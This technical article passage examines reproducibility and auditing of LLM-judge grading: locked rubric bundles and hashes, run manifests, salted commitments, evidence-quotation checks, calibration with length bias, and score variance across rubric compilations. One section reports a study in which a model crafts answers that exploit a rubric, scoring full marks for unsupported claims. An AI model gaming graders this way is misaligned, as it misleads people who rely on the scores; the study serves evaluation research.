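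If the version label is hashed with the rubric, changing "v1" to "v2" changes the digest even when every criterion is the same. Teams usually want this because it ties the label to the contents. To check whether two versions have identical criteria, a team can compute a separate digest of only the traits, items and rules.

### Does the hash guarantee reproducibility?

Hong and colleagues' code for the January version of RULERS prints a hash to the console after compiling the rubric. They write in the README that this hash "guarantees reproducibility" because "any change in the prompt or model interpretation would alter this hash."

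The digest will change if the compiler model interprets the rubric differently and writes different items. It will also change if the model's interpretation is the same but it words one item differently. In either case, the hash shows that the checklist is new but can't be used to recover the old one, so the program has to load the old checklist from the saved bundle.

The README describes no way to reuse an existing bundle in a new run. The arguments it lists cover the data file, the API key, the model, the number of checklist items, the minimum number of quotations and the strength of the calibration step, and every example command starts from the data. Unless the scripts save and reload the bundle without the README mentioning it, a user who runs the same command twice compiles the rubric twice. The second bundle may differ from the first, as happened among the revised paper's three test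 compilations of the ASAP 2.0 rubric, and its hash will then differ too. All essays within one run do share a bundle, and the revised paper describes reuse only within "the same run".

The reason does not hold for scoring. The judge's general instructions are in a separate prompt, outside the bundle. In the January version, that prompt includes instructions to avoid central tendency bias and not to give every trait the same score unless the evidence warrants it. Deleting both instructions would not change the bundle's hash. The judge can also interpret "relevant" in C07 more strictly one day than the next without any file changing.

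The hash covers only some of the command's arguments. The bundle includes the number of items and the minimum number of quotations, so changing either changes the digest. It omits the strength of the calibration step, which affects the final scores, and the name of the judge model.

If two runs report the same bundle hash, and code computed it from the file that each run used, then both runs used the same checklist. This rules out a difference in checklists as the explanation when the scores disagree. In the January paper, Hong and colleagues go further than the README by calling for documentation of rubric versions, calibration data and implementation settings, and by encouraging researchers to share their specifications openly.

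The January scoring prompt also gives the judge the hash. It introduces the rubric as a locked bundle, adds "hash must match" in brackets, and prints the digest above the sentences of the essay. A language model without tools can't carry out this check, because SHA-256 requires 64 rounds of exact arithmetic for every 64 bytes and the prompt doesn't contain the full original file. Even a model that could run code would have no independent hash to compare against, because the same program supplies both the checklist and the hash. If a bug inserted the wrong checklist under the right hash, the judge would grade with the wrong checklist. The printed digest does help identify which bundle each saved prompt came from, but ordinary code has to compare the hashes before the prompt is sent.

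### The run manifest

To repeat a run, another team needs everything that affected the scores. A run manifest is a file that lists all of it and includes a digest for each item that is a file. The table shows a manifest for a grading run with a locked rubric.

| Part of the run | What to record | A change that the bundle hash would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric bundle | The file, its version and its digest | None |
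| Prompts | The full template and its digest | Someone adds "grade strictly" |
| Judge model | Provider, dated model identifier and date of use | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, output limit, any random seed | Temperature goes from 0 to 0.7 |
| Aggregation code | Exact code version and library versions | A rewrite in JavaScript rounds 2.5 to 3, where Python rounds it to 2 |
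| Calibration map | The fitted map and the human-scored texts behind it | Someone refits the map on other essays |
| Input list | An identifier and a digest for each text | A corrected transcript replaces the original |

The calibration map is easy to overlook because it comes last and doesn't call the judge. In the January version of RULERS, Hong and colleagues fit it on 200 human-scored texts per dataset. A different 200 would give a somewhat different map, so some essays would get a different final score from the same checklist answers.

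Existing systems record large parts of such a manifest. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that runs several chatbot benchmarks with interchangeable judges. Each run writes a metadata file with the exact command, all settings (including defaults), start and end times, the versions of the main software libraries, and the source code's Git commit. The file also contains SHA-256 digests of the judge's standing instructions, the template for each question, and the list of benchmark prompts. Turning on explanations, for example, changes the template's digest. The prompt list's digest ignores order, so two runs over the same prompts have the same digest even if one of them shuffled the list.

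Lushtaku and colleagues consider five of these elements enough to fully reconstruct any evaluation: the commit, the library versions, the settings, the command and the prompt digests. This is nearly right for a judge that runs on the team's own machine, though a commit doesn't include uncommitted edits. With a hosted judge, the settings identify the model only by name. Lushtaku and colleagues ran nearly all of their judging through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosted models, and they warn that closed models can change or disappear.

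A model name can be ambiguous even on the day of the run. The example commands for RULERS use `gpt-4o`. According to Lushtaku and colleagues, one version of the multilingual benchmark m-Arena-Hard used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as its default judge and the next used `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`. A manifest that lists only `gpt-4o` does not identify which of the two did the grading.

An essay grader should hash the essay texts themselves. JudgeArena's digest covers the index numbers of its prompts, which works for a published benchmark whose contents don't change. But a school might transcribe a scanned essay again and keep its number, so a hash of the numbers would stay the same even though the judge was given a different text.

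Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, hash the contents. OASIS is a grading platform that UT Southwestern Medical Center has used since 2023 for clinical skills exams, with more than 7,000 recordings and written notes so far. Its rubric editor saves an unchangeable snapshot each time an evaluator accepts a revision, and each run keeps a copy of the rubric version it used. The run also keeps the prompts as sent, the provider and model names, the raw and processed answers, and any decision by a human reviewer to accept or override a score. The platform then gives each grading task two digests:

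$$\text{input key} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{rubric hash} + \text{file hash} + \text{prompt key})$$

$$\text{output key} = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{input key} + \text{model} + \text{provider})$$

The plus signs mean joining the pieces, and the prompt key is a short name such as `organization`. If a task concerns only part of a recording, its input key also includes the time range. Two models that grade the same note under the same rubric share an input key, so their scores are directly comparable. If both keys match an earlier task, OASIS returns the stored answer instead of calling the model again.

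This saves money, but it complicates any test of repeatability, because identical scores from grading an exam twice may show only that the stored answers are still there. Neither key formula includes the temperature, so a user who changed it and graded again could get the old answer back. The prompt key is a name, so a change to the wording around the rubric item would not change the key. The keys work for finding earlier results, but they can't replace the full record of the run. Shakur and colleagues point out that even keeping a copy of an open model's weights isn't enough to reproduce a score exactly, because the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), the serving software and the numerical precision can all affect it.

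A manifest serves machines and auditors, but a published study also has to explain its choices to readers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for researchers who use LLM judges. The questions cover the model's family, version, size, date of access and sampling settings, and the reason for choosing it. They also cover the final prompts, how the final score is produced, and whether the code is public. Many published studies omit some of this information. The paper mentions studies that name "ChatGPT" without a version, leave out the settings or print only part of the prompt.

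None of the 45 questions asks for a hash, so readers who have only a card must trust that the prompt in the appendix is the one the judge received. A manifest lets them confirm this, but on its own it may not explain why anyone chose those criteria. The manifest doesn't need to include the compiler's model or prompt for a rerun, since the bundle is already fixed. But anyone checking the bundle against the guidelines will need the original rubric, and the compilation prompt would help.

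### Publishing the hash before grading

LLJ Cards asks whether the researchers changed their criteria after tuning the judge. Readers normally have to trust the answer, but a hash can provide evidence if the researchers publish it early enough.

Suppose a company plans to compare its chatbot with two competitors and wants to keep its checklist private until the results are out. This is reasonable because, as Hong and colleagues warn in the January paper, people can exploit a standardized judge once they know its criteria. The company first publishes the bundle's digest on a site that dates its posts and doesn't allow edits. It then collects the answers, grades them, and releases the bundle with the results. Anyone can hash the bundle and compare the result with the published digest. If they match, the company had that exact checklist on the earlier date and didn't rewrite it after seeing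 who won. Cryptographers call the published digest a commitment, and releasing the bundle opens the commitment. If the checklist must stay private for longer, an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can do the comparison instead.

How much the check proves depends largely on when the company published the digest. A company could grade the answers privately in March, adjust the checklist, publish the digest in April and still pass. Committing before the answers exist is safer. A company could also publish digests of ten different checklists and later reveal only the one under which it won, so readers need to know how many digests it published. A match also doesn't show that the judge used the committed checklist. To check that, readers need the prompts and outputs from the run.

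If the company commits only to the bundle, it could still change the judge model, the scoring prompt or the aggregation rule until its chatbot came first. It can prevent most such manipulation by putting everything it has decided in advance into a manifest and publishing the manifest's digest. After the run, it records the start time and the answers in a second file.

### Guessable rubrics and salts

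A digest hides a bundle's contents only if nobody can guess them. Anyone can run SHA-256, so someone with a guess can hash it and see whether the digest matches. Twenty newly written items are hard to guess exactly, but the secret part of a bundle may have few possible values. Suppose a scholarship committee publishes its four traits and all its items but keeps the weights secret, and each weight is a whole number from 1 to 5. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible bundles. An applicant who knows the file format can hash all of them in under a second and find out which trait counts most.

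A bundle that a model compiled from a public rubric may also be less secret than it looks, because an outsider can run the same model on the same rubric and published prompt many times. An exact match would be unlikely for a long checklist, but it becomes more likely as the checklist gets shorter and the model's output more predictable.

The standard protection is a salt, a string of random bytes that the committee adds before hashing:

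$$c = \mathrm{SHA256}(r \,\|\, b)$$

Here $b$ is the canonical bundle, $r$ is the salt, $\|$ means joining the two, and $c$ is the digest to publish. With a salt of 32 random bytes, the applicant would have to try each of the 625 bundles with up to $2^{256}$ salts, which is infeasible. The committee keeps the salt secret until it releases the bundle, then publishes both so that anyone can recompute $c$. The salt must come from a secure random generator, because an applicant could guess a date or the committee's name. The committee also must not lose the salt, because it needs it to prove what it committed to.

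The plain digest has to stay private for just as long. RULERS prints it to the console when it locks the bundle. If the committee shared that output along with its salted commitment, the applicant could ignore the salt and test the 625 bundles against the plain digest.

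## Scoring a text with the locked checklist

Grading can start once code has confirmed the bundle's hash. In the revised RULERS paper, Hong and colleagues follow one ASAP 2.0 essay through every step. A sixth grader wrote it for a prompt called "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves", which required arguing, from the point of view of a man named Luke, that others should join the Seagoing Cowboys program. The human score and the RULERS score are both 4 out of 6. The abridged published trace shows answers to only seven of the 20 checklist items.

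### Numbered sentences and paragraphs

Code first splits the essay into sentences and paragraphs and numbers both from 0. When the judge quotes the essay, it must give the number of the sentence or paragraph so that code can look for the quoted words only there.

Student writing is hard to split into sentences. If a writer leaves out most of the periods, half a page may become a single "sentence", and its number will do little to help an auditor find the evidence. A simple splitter may also cut a sentence in two after "Mr.", and a quotation that runs across the cut will match neither half. In the January paper, Hong and colleagues warn that such errors can lead to missing or fragmented evidence. Two splitters can number the same essay differently, so the run manifest should record the splitter's version.

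### The judge's answers

Next, the language model receives the numbered sentences and paragraphs together with the traits, checklist and evidence rules. It summarizes each paragraph, picks out the topic sentence, and then answers all 20 items with 0, 1 or 2.

| Item | Answer | Evidence from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| C01: States a clear position | 2 | Sentence 0: "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" |
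| C07: Uses relevant evidence from the source | 2 | Sentence 14: "It made me more aware of people of other countries and their needs." |
| C09: Explains how the evidence supports the position | 1 | Sentence 14 again, with the sentence that introduces it |
| C13: Orders reasons coherently | 1 | A sentence from paragraph 1 saying that people should join "for a few different reasons" |
| C16: Maintains a focused flow | 1 | A diagnosis that the structure is recognizable but formulaic, with two short quotations |
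| C18: Controls grammar, spelling and mechanics | 1 | Sentence 28: "oppurtunity of a lifetime" |
| C20: Is readable enough for the task | 1 | A diagnosis that repeated errors affect readability, with lower confidence |

The answer to C07 depends on the source article, but the simplified prompt in the revised paper has no field for the article. If the full prompt also lacks one, the judge can see that the student put sentence 14 in quotation marks but can't check whether the words come from the article.

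The judge also explains why each trait's score is not one level higher or lower. For the evidence trait, it wrote that the essay uses the source but that some of its explanation stays general. These explanations don't override the checklist. The judge writes them before code calculates the trait scores, so it may justify a different score from the calculated one.

### From answers to trait scores

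Code now turns the answers into a score for each trait. If trait $k$ has $n_k$ items and $d_j$ is the answer to item $j$, the calculation is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_j d_j}{2n_k}, \qquad s_k = \mathrm{Clamp}_{[1,S]}\big(\mathrm{Round}(1+(S-1)\mu_k)\big)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the available points that the essay earned, from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the top of the scale. The second formula maps that share linearly onto the scale from 1 to $S$ and rounds the result. The clamp limits the score to that scale, but it never changes the score because the share is always between 0 and 1.

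Suppose a trait has five items and the judge answers 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The essay has earned 6 of 10 points, so $\mu$ is 0.6 and the score is 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. If the judge changes one of the 1s to a 2, $\mu$ rises to 0.7 and the result is 4.5. The formula doesn't specify how to round ties. The rule usually taught in school rounds 4.5 up to 5, but Python's built-in `round()` returns 4 because it rounds ties to the even number, according to the documentation that serhiy.storchaka (2018) quotes in a reply on Python's bug tracker. Whether the changed answer raises the trait score by a full point or not at all therefore depends on the program's rounding rule.

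The rounding rule affects more than this one case. On a five-item trait scored from 1 to 6, every odd total is a tie.

| Points out of 10 | Before rounding | Ties go to the even number | Ties go up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
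| 10 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |

When ties go to the even number, scores of 3 and 5 each have only one total that leads to them, while 2 and 4 each have three. When ties go up, each score from 2 to 6 has two. Rounding to the even number therefore makes 3 and 5 harder to get, for reasons unrelated to the rubric. That rule is sensible when someone will add up many rounded figures, because it stops the sum from drifting upward. A team has to lock its rounding rule along with the checklist. It could also avoid the problem by passing the unrounded 4.5 to the calibration step, but the published trace passes on whole numbers.

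The Seagoing Cowboys essay got 4 for claim and position, 4 for evidence, 3 for organization and 3 for language. The printed answers don't fully explain the two 3s. The four printed answers for organization and language are all 1s, but a trait with only 1s comes to 3.5, which both rounding rules turn into a 4. If code applied the formula as published, the judge must have answered 0 on at least one unprinted item in each of these traits. A student challenging either score would most need to see those unprinted answers.

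### Checking the quotations

Code also checks the judge's quotations. It looks for a quotation from a single sentence in the sentence the judge cited, and for a longer passage in the cited paragraph. The quotation for C01 passes only because the judge kept the student's misspellings, "defineatly" and "Saegoing".

For this essay, the trace records eight pieces of evidence, all valid. The evidence rules require exactly that many, two for each of four traits, so most of the 20 answers apparently have no quotation of their own. The counts of items with sentence quotations also disagree. One part of the trace gives four, another gives two, and the printed answers include three. The mismatch probably comes from shortening the example and doesn't affect the score, but an auditor would not be satisfied with a log that contained it.

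A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the essay, not that they justify the answer. For C13, which is about the order of the reasons, the judge quoted a sentence in which the student announces "a few different reasons". The check passes because the student did write this. But the same sentence could introduce reasons in a very good order or in no order at all, so the judge could have cited it just as well for a 0 or a 2.

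Testing for support takes a second judgment. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), on clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, uses a separate LLM judge for this. The second judge receives a claim and the verbatim quotation behind it, and may not use outside knowledge. If the claim goes further than the quotation, the judge decides whether it overstates a point in the quotation or adds a new one. When it can't choose between two verdicts, it picks the one that gives the claim less credit. A check like this would probably reject the evidence for C13. However, it requires another model call, and the result can vary from run to run, while a string comparison always gives the same result.

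An answer of 0 is harder to check because it means that something is missing, and there may be nothing to quote. If the judge finds no explanation of the evidence, an auditor can confirm this only by reading the whole essay. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how AI models use retrieved web pages, uses an LLM grader that can pass an answer but not fail it. The grader must support each finding with a verbatim quotation, which code then verifies. Unfavorable findings and unverified quotations go to a person. This is a much stronger safeguard than string matching alone, but it takes a lot of work. The researchers graded 4,108 answers by hand.

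### Good quotations that fail the check

Exact matching can also reject good evidence. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a judge that decides whether an AI assistant's answer breaks a rule in a professional code of ethics. For prohibitions, the judge has to quote the part of the answer that breaks the rule. Exact matching found the quotation in only 62.3% of 1,343 such verdicts.

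The exact check rejected 506 quotations. Most of these failures were harmless, since five out of six of the rejected quotations had a recognizable source in the answer. In 288 cases, the judge had left out markdown symbols, such as the asterisks that make a word bold. In another 133, it had shortened or reordered the words. The remaining 85 quotations were absent from the answer. Student essays contain little markdown, but they contain misspellings, irregular spacing and curly quotation marks that a model may change as it copies.

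The simplest remedy is to remove formatting from both the text and the quotation before comparing them. This would have recovered the 288 quotations without accepting anything the assistant hadn't written. Shortened and reordered quotations need a looser test. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes matching each citation to the closest passage after it is generated, and reports substantial gains over its baseline. However, loose matching could accept a quotation that drops the word "not", because the wording is still very close to the original. The matching rule affects which evidence counts, so a team should lock it too.

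### The January cap and the revised flags

In the January version of RULERS, failed quotations could lower the score directly. If a trait had fewer than $m$ valid quotations, code applied a cap:

$$s_k \leftarrow \min(s_k,\ \tau-1)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest score that requires full evidence. Suppose $m$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 4. A trait with a score of 5 and only one valid quotation drops to 3. If the second quotation failed because the judge changed the student's "defineatly" to "definitely", the student loses two points for the judge's copying error. Students who misspell many words give the judge more chances to make that error, so they would probably be affected most.

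Hong and colleagues wrote that the cap made high scores "mathematically impossible without verifiable grounding". This is true of the trait scores if "grounding" means only that the quotations appear in the essay. Two irrelevant quotations would satisfy the rule. The cap limits the final score less, because calibration comes afterwards and can raise it again.

It is also unclear how many quotations the rule requires. The formula counts them per trait. But in the README for the January code, Hong and colleagues describe $m$ as the minimum for each high checklist answer, and in the scoring prompt they ask for exactly $m$ per trait. If $m$ is 2, a trait with five answers of 2 needs two quotations under the formula and ten under the README. Anyone who builds a similar system should state which count applies.

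The revised version replaces the cap with checks that depend on the item's evidence type. A weakly groundable item such as C20 does not count as a failed quotation. In this essay, C20 lowered the confidence attached to the result but did not trigger a human review.

This penalizes students less when the judge miscopies a word, but it no longer guarantees, as the cap did, that missing evidence can only lower a trait's score. In the revision, weak evidence affects the final score through the calibration step, along with the other signals. Hong and colleagues mention the number of invalid quotations as one of these signals, but the list of inputs for this essay includes only confidence and uncertainty. The calibration data determine how much these affect the score and in which direction. If low confidence went with high human scores in those data, the map could raise scores when confidence is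 low.

### Calibration to the human scale

The last step is calibration, which runs entirely in code. The code fits the calibration map once on human-scored essays and then applies it unchanged to every other essay, so a student's final score doesn't depend on who else is in the batch.

LLM judges need this step because they tend to avoid the ends of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0. About 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human graders' scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6.

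For the Seagoing Cowboys essay, the inputs to the calibration map are

$$\phi = [4,\ 4,\ 3,\ 3,\ \log(1+2307),\ 0.85,\ 0.15,\ 0]$$

The first four numbers are the trait scores. The next numbers are the essay's length on a logarithmic scale, the confidence, the uncertainty, and a tie indicator, which presumably marks essays with the same score on every trait.

The map combines these inputs by ridge regression. In its basic form, this method finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

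$$\sum_i \big(y_i - b - w\cdot\phi_i\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the human score of calibration essay $i$. The first part measures the prediction errors. The second part penalizes large weights, which helps when the inputs overlap (confidence and uncertainty add up to 1 here) or when there are few essays. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The example commands in the README use 1.0 for ASAP 2.0, 2.5 for SummHF and 0.5 for DREsS.

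The revised paper describes the regression as second-order, which normally means that it also uses the square of each input and the product of each pair. With eight inputs, this would make 44 terms, all fitted on at most 200 essays. The added terms also make the map harder to explain. If the regression multiplies length by the evidence score, an extra paragraph can raise one student's score more than another's.

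The regression gives each essay a number $z$, which need not be whole. A second calculation then matches the spread of these numbers to the spread of human scores:

$$g(z) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{model}}(z)\big)$$

$F_{\text{model}}(z)$ is the share of calibration essays whose number is $z$ or lower. The inverse of $F_{\text{human}}$ gives the human score at the same position in the ranking. The January version calls the whole step Wasserstein Generative Regression, after a measure of how far one distribution must move to match another.

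Of the 1,000 essays that Rangel and Davalos sampled, for example, 79 had a human score of 1, 267 had a 2, 372 had a 3, 210 had a 4, 62 had a 5 and 10 had a 6. About 72% scored 3 or lower and about 93% scored 4 or lower, so an essay whose $z$ is higher than that of 80% of the others gets a 4. Only the top 1% get a 6. A calibration set of 200 essays would contain about two 6s, so the cutoff for a 6 would depend on very little data.

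The matching step can't reverse the order of two essays, since a higher $z$ never leads to a lower score. The regression before it can, because an essay with lower trait scores can rank above another if its length or confidence makes up the difference. Hong and colleagues write in the January paper that calibration preserves the ranking from the evidence-checked scoring, but this is true only of the matching step.

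The Seagoing Cowboys essay has a mean trait score of 3.50, which calibration turned into 4.00. Rounding the mean would also have given 4 under either rule for ties, so the essay illustrates the procedure well but doesn't show what calibration adds.

### Essay length and the audit trail

The fifth input, essay length, does not correspond to anything in the rubric. Its value of 2,307 is presumably in characters, because Rangel and Davalos report a median of only 296 words for essays on this prompt. That would make this essay roughly 400 words long.

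Length helps the map predict human scores because human scores correlate with length more strongly than LLM scores do. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, and a median of 0.42 between length and LLM scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar gap on ASAP 2.0, with ordinary correlations of 0.71 for human graders and 0.47 for Llama-3.1-70B. After calibration on 100 essays, length alone reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than the 0.621 that Rangel and Davalos got by combining the scores of the three best open-weight models. The model scores and length together reached 0.758.

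They also print one of their fitted formulas, which shows how much length can matter:

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,\bar m + 1.39\,\ell$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average score from the three models and $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of the number of words. All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3, and the formula raised this to a final score of 4. With the same model scores but half as many words, the essay would have stayed at 3. Doubling the length adds 0.96 to $s$, the same as raising every model's score by 1.7 points.

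RULERS has its own calibration map, but the published trace omits the fitted weights, so readers can't tell how much length contributed to this essay's 4. An auditor can trace the trait scores back through the checklist answers to the rubric, but the calibration step combines those scores with length, which no checklist item covers. Two essays with the same 20 answers and the same confidence could get different final scores because one is longer, and the checklist would not explain the difference.

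Longer essays often develop their arguments more fully, and the ASAP 2.0 rubric rewards development, so length may partly make up for what the checklist misses. But human graders may also reward length for its own sake, and the regression can't separate the two effects. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature when the decision has serious consequences. They suggest reporting how well length alone predicts the scores, so that readers can see how much a judge adds. They also found that the effect of length differs between prompts. On essays about car-free cities, the longest in their sample, a formula fitted on the other six prompts did worse than the best uncalibrated model. Human scores correlated least with length on the Seagoing Cowboys prompt (0.58), so a single map for all of ASAP 2.0 could give length too much weight there.

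A common test for length bias would probably not detect the problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated data, subtracts the human score from the LLM score and tests whether the difference grows with length. In its example, LLM scores rose by 0.23 points more than human scores for each standard deviation of length, which the earlier checks of reliability and agreement had missed. But RULERS calibrates its final scores to fit human scores. If the human graders rewarded length, well-calibrated scores also rise with length, and the difference between the two no longer grows.

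Comparing the final scores with the trait scores from the same run is more informative. A team can also refit the map without length and list the essays whose final scores change. Those scores depended on how much the student wrote, so a teacher could reread the essays before releasing the grades.

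## How scores behave with and without a locked rubric

Locking a rubric matters only if compiling it again would change the scores. Researchers can test this by generating a rubric several times, scoring the same texts under each version, and comparing the score differences between versions with those between repeated runs under one version. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) did this for code in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*.

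### Three checklists for each coding task

Each text in this study is a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. For each problem, an AI agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) explores the project and writes about ten yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A judge, GPT-5.4, then reads the patch and answers the criteria without seeing their weights. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets, from 0 to 1.

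Gerek and colleagues selected 100 problems and had the agent write three separate checklists for each, using the same model and instructions every time. They took four patches per problem: the project's own fix, and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring patches from a group of AI systems. The judge scored each patch five times under each checklist, for a total of 15 scores per patch.

Under a single checklist, a patch's five scores had an average standard deviation of 0.0200. The standard deviation between checklists, calculated from the average of the five scores under each of the three checklists, was 0.0814, about four times as large. Averaging removes most of the judge's own inconsistency, so nearly all of the 0.0814 comes from differences between the checklists.

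Squaring these figures gives variances, which can be added. If the agent wrote a new checklist for every run, the checklist would account for about 94% of the variance in a patch's score and the judge for the other 6%. Using one checklist throughout would cut the standard deviation between runs from about 0.084 to 0.020.

Changing the checklist also changed how the patches ranked. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.960 between repeated runs under one checklist but only 0.73 to 0.75 between checklists. Any two checklists put the four patches in the same order for only 33 to 37 of the 100 problems. In a larger set of 1,451 patches, a patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between checklists.

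Summary figures showed little of this. The three sets of checklists averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria and divided their weight among the four kinds of criterion almost identically. They were also about equally good at telling working patches from faulty ones. On the same problem, a patch that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them with probability 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818.

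The four-to-one ratio may not hold for essays. The agent had no written guidelines and had to infer the requirements from a problem report and the code. A compiler that works from a full rubric has less freedom, so its checklists probably vary less. The checklists were also short. Replacing one of ten yes-or-no criteria can move the score by about 0.1, roughly twice as much as replacing one of twenty.

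### Verdicts that change with the rubric

A small change in score can reverse a verdict that depends on which of two answers scores higher. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this with questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Another reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores this answer and an honest one, and a further model checks whether the first answer makes claims the evidence doesn't support. The rubric counts as exploited if the first answer makes such claims and still scores at least as well as the honest one.

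One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric from one of Anthropic's Sonnet models gave "0.0%" full marks on one criterion, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the evidence gave no basis for any figure, scored 36.

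Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write six rubrics for each of 45 difficult questions. For 27 of the questions, some of the six rubrics were exploited and others were not. With three rubrics per question, there were 7 such questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The figure of 27 overstates the effect of the rubric. The 45 questions were ones on which at least two of three models had already produced exploitable rubrics, and six rubrics give more chances for disagreement than three. Each new rubric also needed a new attempt to exploit it and new judgments, which vary even when the rubric stays the same. When Qin and colleagues repeated the process with the rubrics unchanged, 3 of 22 verdicts flipped. At that rate, noise alone would give mixed verdicts on roughly 12 to 16 of the 45 questions after six runs, depending on whether the noise is concentrated in a few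 questions or spread evenly. The choice of rubric may therefore explain only about half of the 27.

The honest answers give a cleaner comparison because their wording never changed. On 20 questions with rubrics by GPT-5.6 Sol, an honest answer's score varied about twice as much between rubrics as between repeated runs under one rubric. Qin and colleagues treat this result as unconfirmed because the first ten questions had suggested a much larger effect. Three rounds of rubrics were exploited on 7, 7 and 6 of the 20 questions, so the overall rate barely changed, but three questions changed verdict between rounds.

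### Stable averages over a whole benchmark

Xie, Huang and colleagues report much greater stability in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025). Their method, which Roy and colleagues tested under the name Auto-Rubric, starts with pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It extracts criteria that explain those preferences and condenses them into a rubric. 70 pairs are enough to do this. They ran the whole process five times on different samples of pairs and got a different rubric each time.

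They then measured how often a judge with each rubric picked the best answer. On RewardBench2, a benchmark where most questions come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, the judge Qwen3-32B averaged 82.15% across the five rubrics, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points. It averaged 75.62% without a rubric, so any of the five would have been a clear improvement. Across two judges and four benchmarks, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.38 points.

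This result concerns totals, so it doesn't contradict the results for patches. Two rubrics that each lead to the right choice on 82% of questions can still disagree on up to 36% of them if their errors fall on different questions. Xie and colleagues also took the majority of five or ten votes on three of the four benchmarks, which reduces the judge's own inconsistency. Each rubric condensed about 60 criteria, so one odd criterion had little influence.

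Their figures still show some effect of the rubric. In all eight combinations of judge and benchmark, accuracy varied at least twice as much across the five rubrics as across five runs without a rubric. Variation this small hardly matters when comparing two chatbots on a benchmark of thousands of questions, but it can matter to a student who gets one score on one essay, because the differences between rubrics do not average out.

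### Three compilations in RULERS

The revised RULERS paper also reports how much the evidence types varied when Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times. Besides the essay and summary datasets, the revision includes WebNLG, a set of short texts generated by computer from structured facts and rated by people for meaning, grammar and fluency. The table gives the average number of items with each type of evidence, with standard deviations.

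| Dataset | Local quote | Passage | Whole document | Weakly groundable | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 6.00 ± 1.73 | 7.00 ± 0.00 | 7.00 ± 1.73 | 0 | 20 ± 0 |
| SummHF | 11.67 ± 7.23 | 4.67 ± 4.04 | 3.67 ± 3.21 | 0 | 20 ± 0 |
| DREsS | 8.33 ± 1.53 | 7.00 ± 0.00 | 4.67 ± 1.53 | 0 | 20 ± 0 |
| WebNLG | 10.67 ± 8.08 | 4.00 ± 3.46 | 3.33 ± 2.89 | 2.00 ± 1.73 | 20 ± 0 |

The last column shows only that the model followed an instruction, because the prompt requires exactly 20 items. The prompt leaves the evidence types to the model, and they varied widely on SummHF and WebNLG.

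For SummHF, only one set of whole-number counts fits the averages and standard deviations. One compilation labeled all 20 items as local quotes. The other two labeled 8 and 7 items as local quotes and split the rest between passages and the whole document. WebNLG shows the same pattern, with 20 local quotes in one compilation and 6 in each of the others.

This difference would affect grading. The SummHF rubric covers coherence, accuracy and coverage. Under the bundle with 20 local quotes, the judge would have to support every answer with a quotation from a single sentence, even for coverage, where the usual fault is an omission. A team that compiled the rubric only once could easily have locked that bundle without knowing that the same prompt often produces a quite different one.

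Hong and colleagues conclude from the three compilations that the process largely preserves the rubric's intent. This has some support, since the traits were the same each time and unsupported items were rare. But they don't report how the same texts scored under the three bundles, so the effect on grades is unknown.

### One locked bundle or an average of several

The score of text $i$ under bundle $b$ on run $r$ can be written as

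$$s_{ibr} = m_i + a_b + c_{ib} + e_{ibr}$$

Here $m_i$ is the text's average score over all the bundles that the compiler might produce. $a_b$ is how much bundle $b$ raises or lowers the scores of all texts, and $c_{ib}$ is its additional effect on this text's score. $e_{ibr}$ is the variation in the judge's scoring from run to run.

If each run uses a new bundle, the last three terms all vary. Locking the bundle makes $a_b$ and $c_{ib}$ constant, so only $e_{ibr}$ varies, but the constants still affect the score. Suppose the locked bundle includes item C09, on explaining the evidence, and another compilation would have omitted it. Students who quote without explaining then lose points because of which bundle the team happened to lock. They lose those points on every run, so repeating the grading would never reveal the problem.

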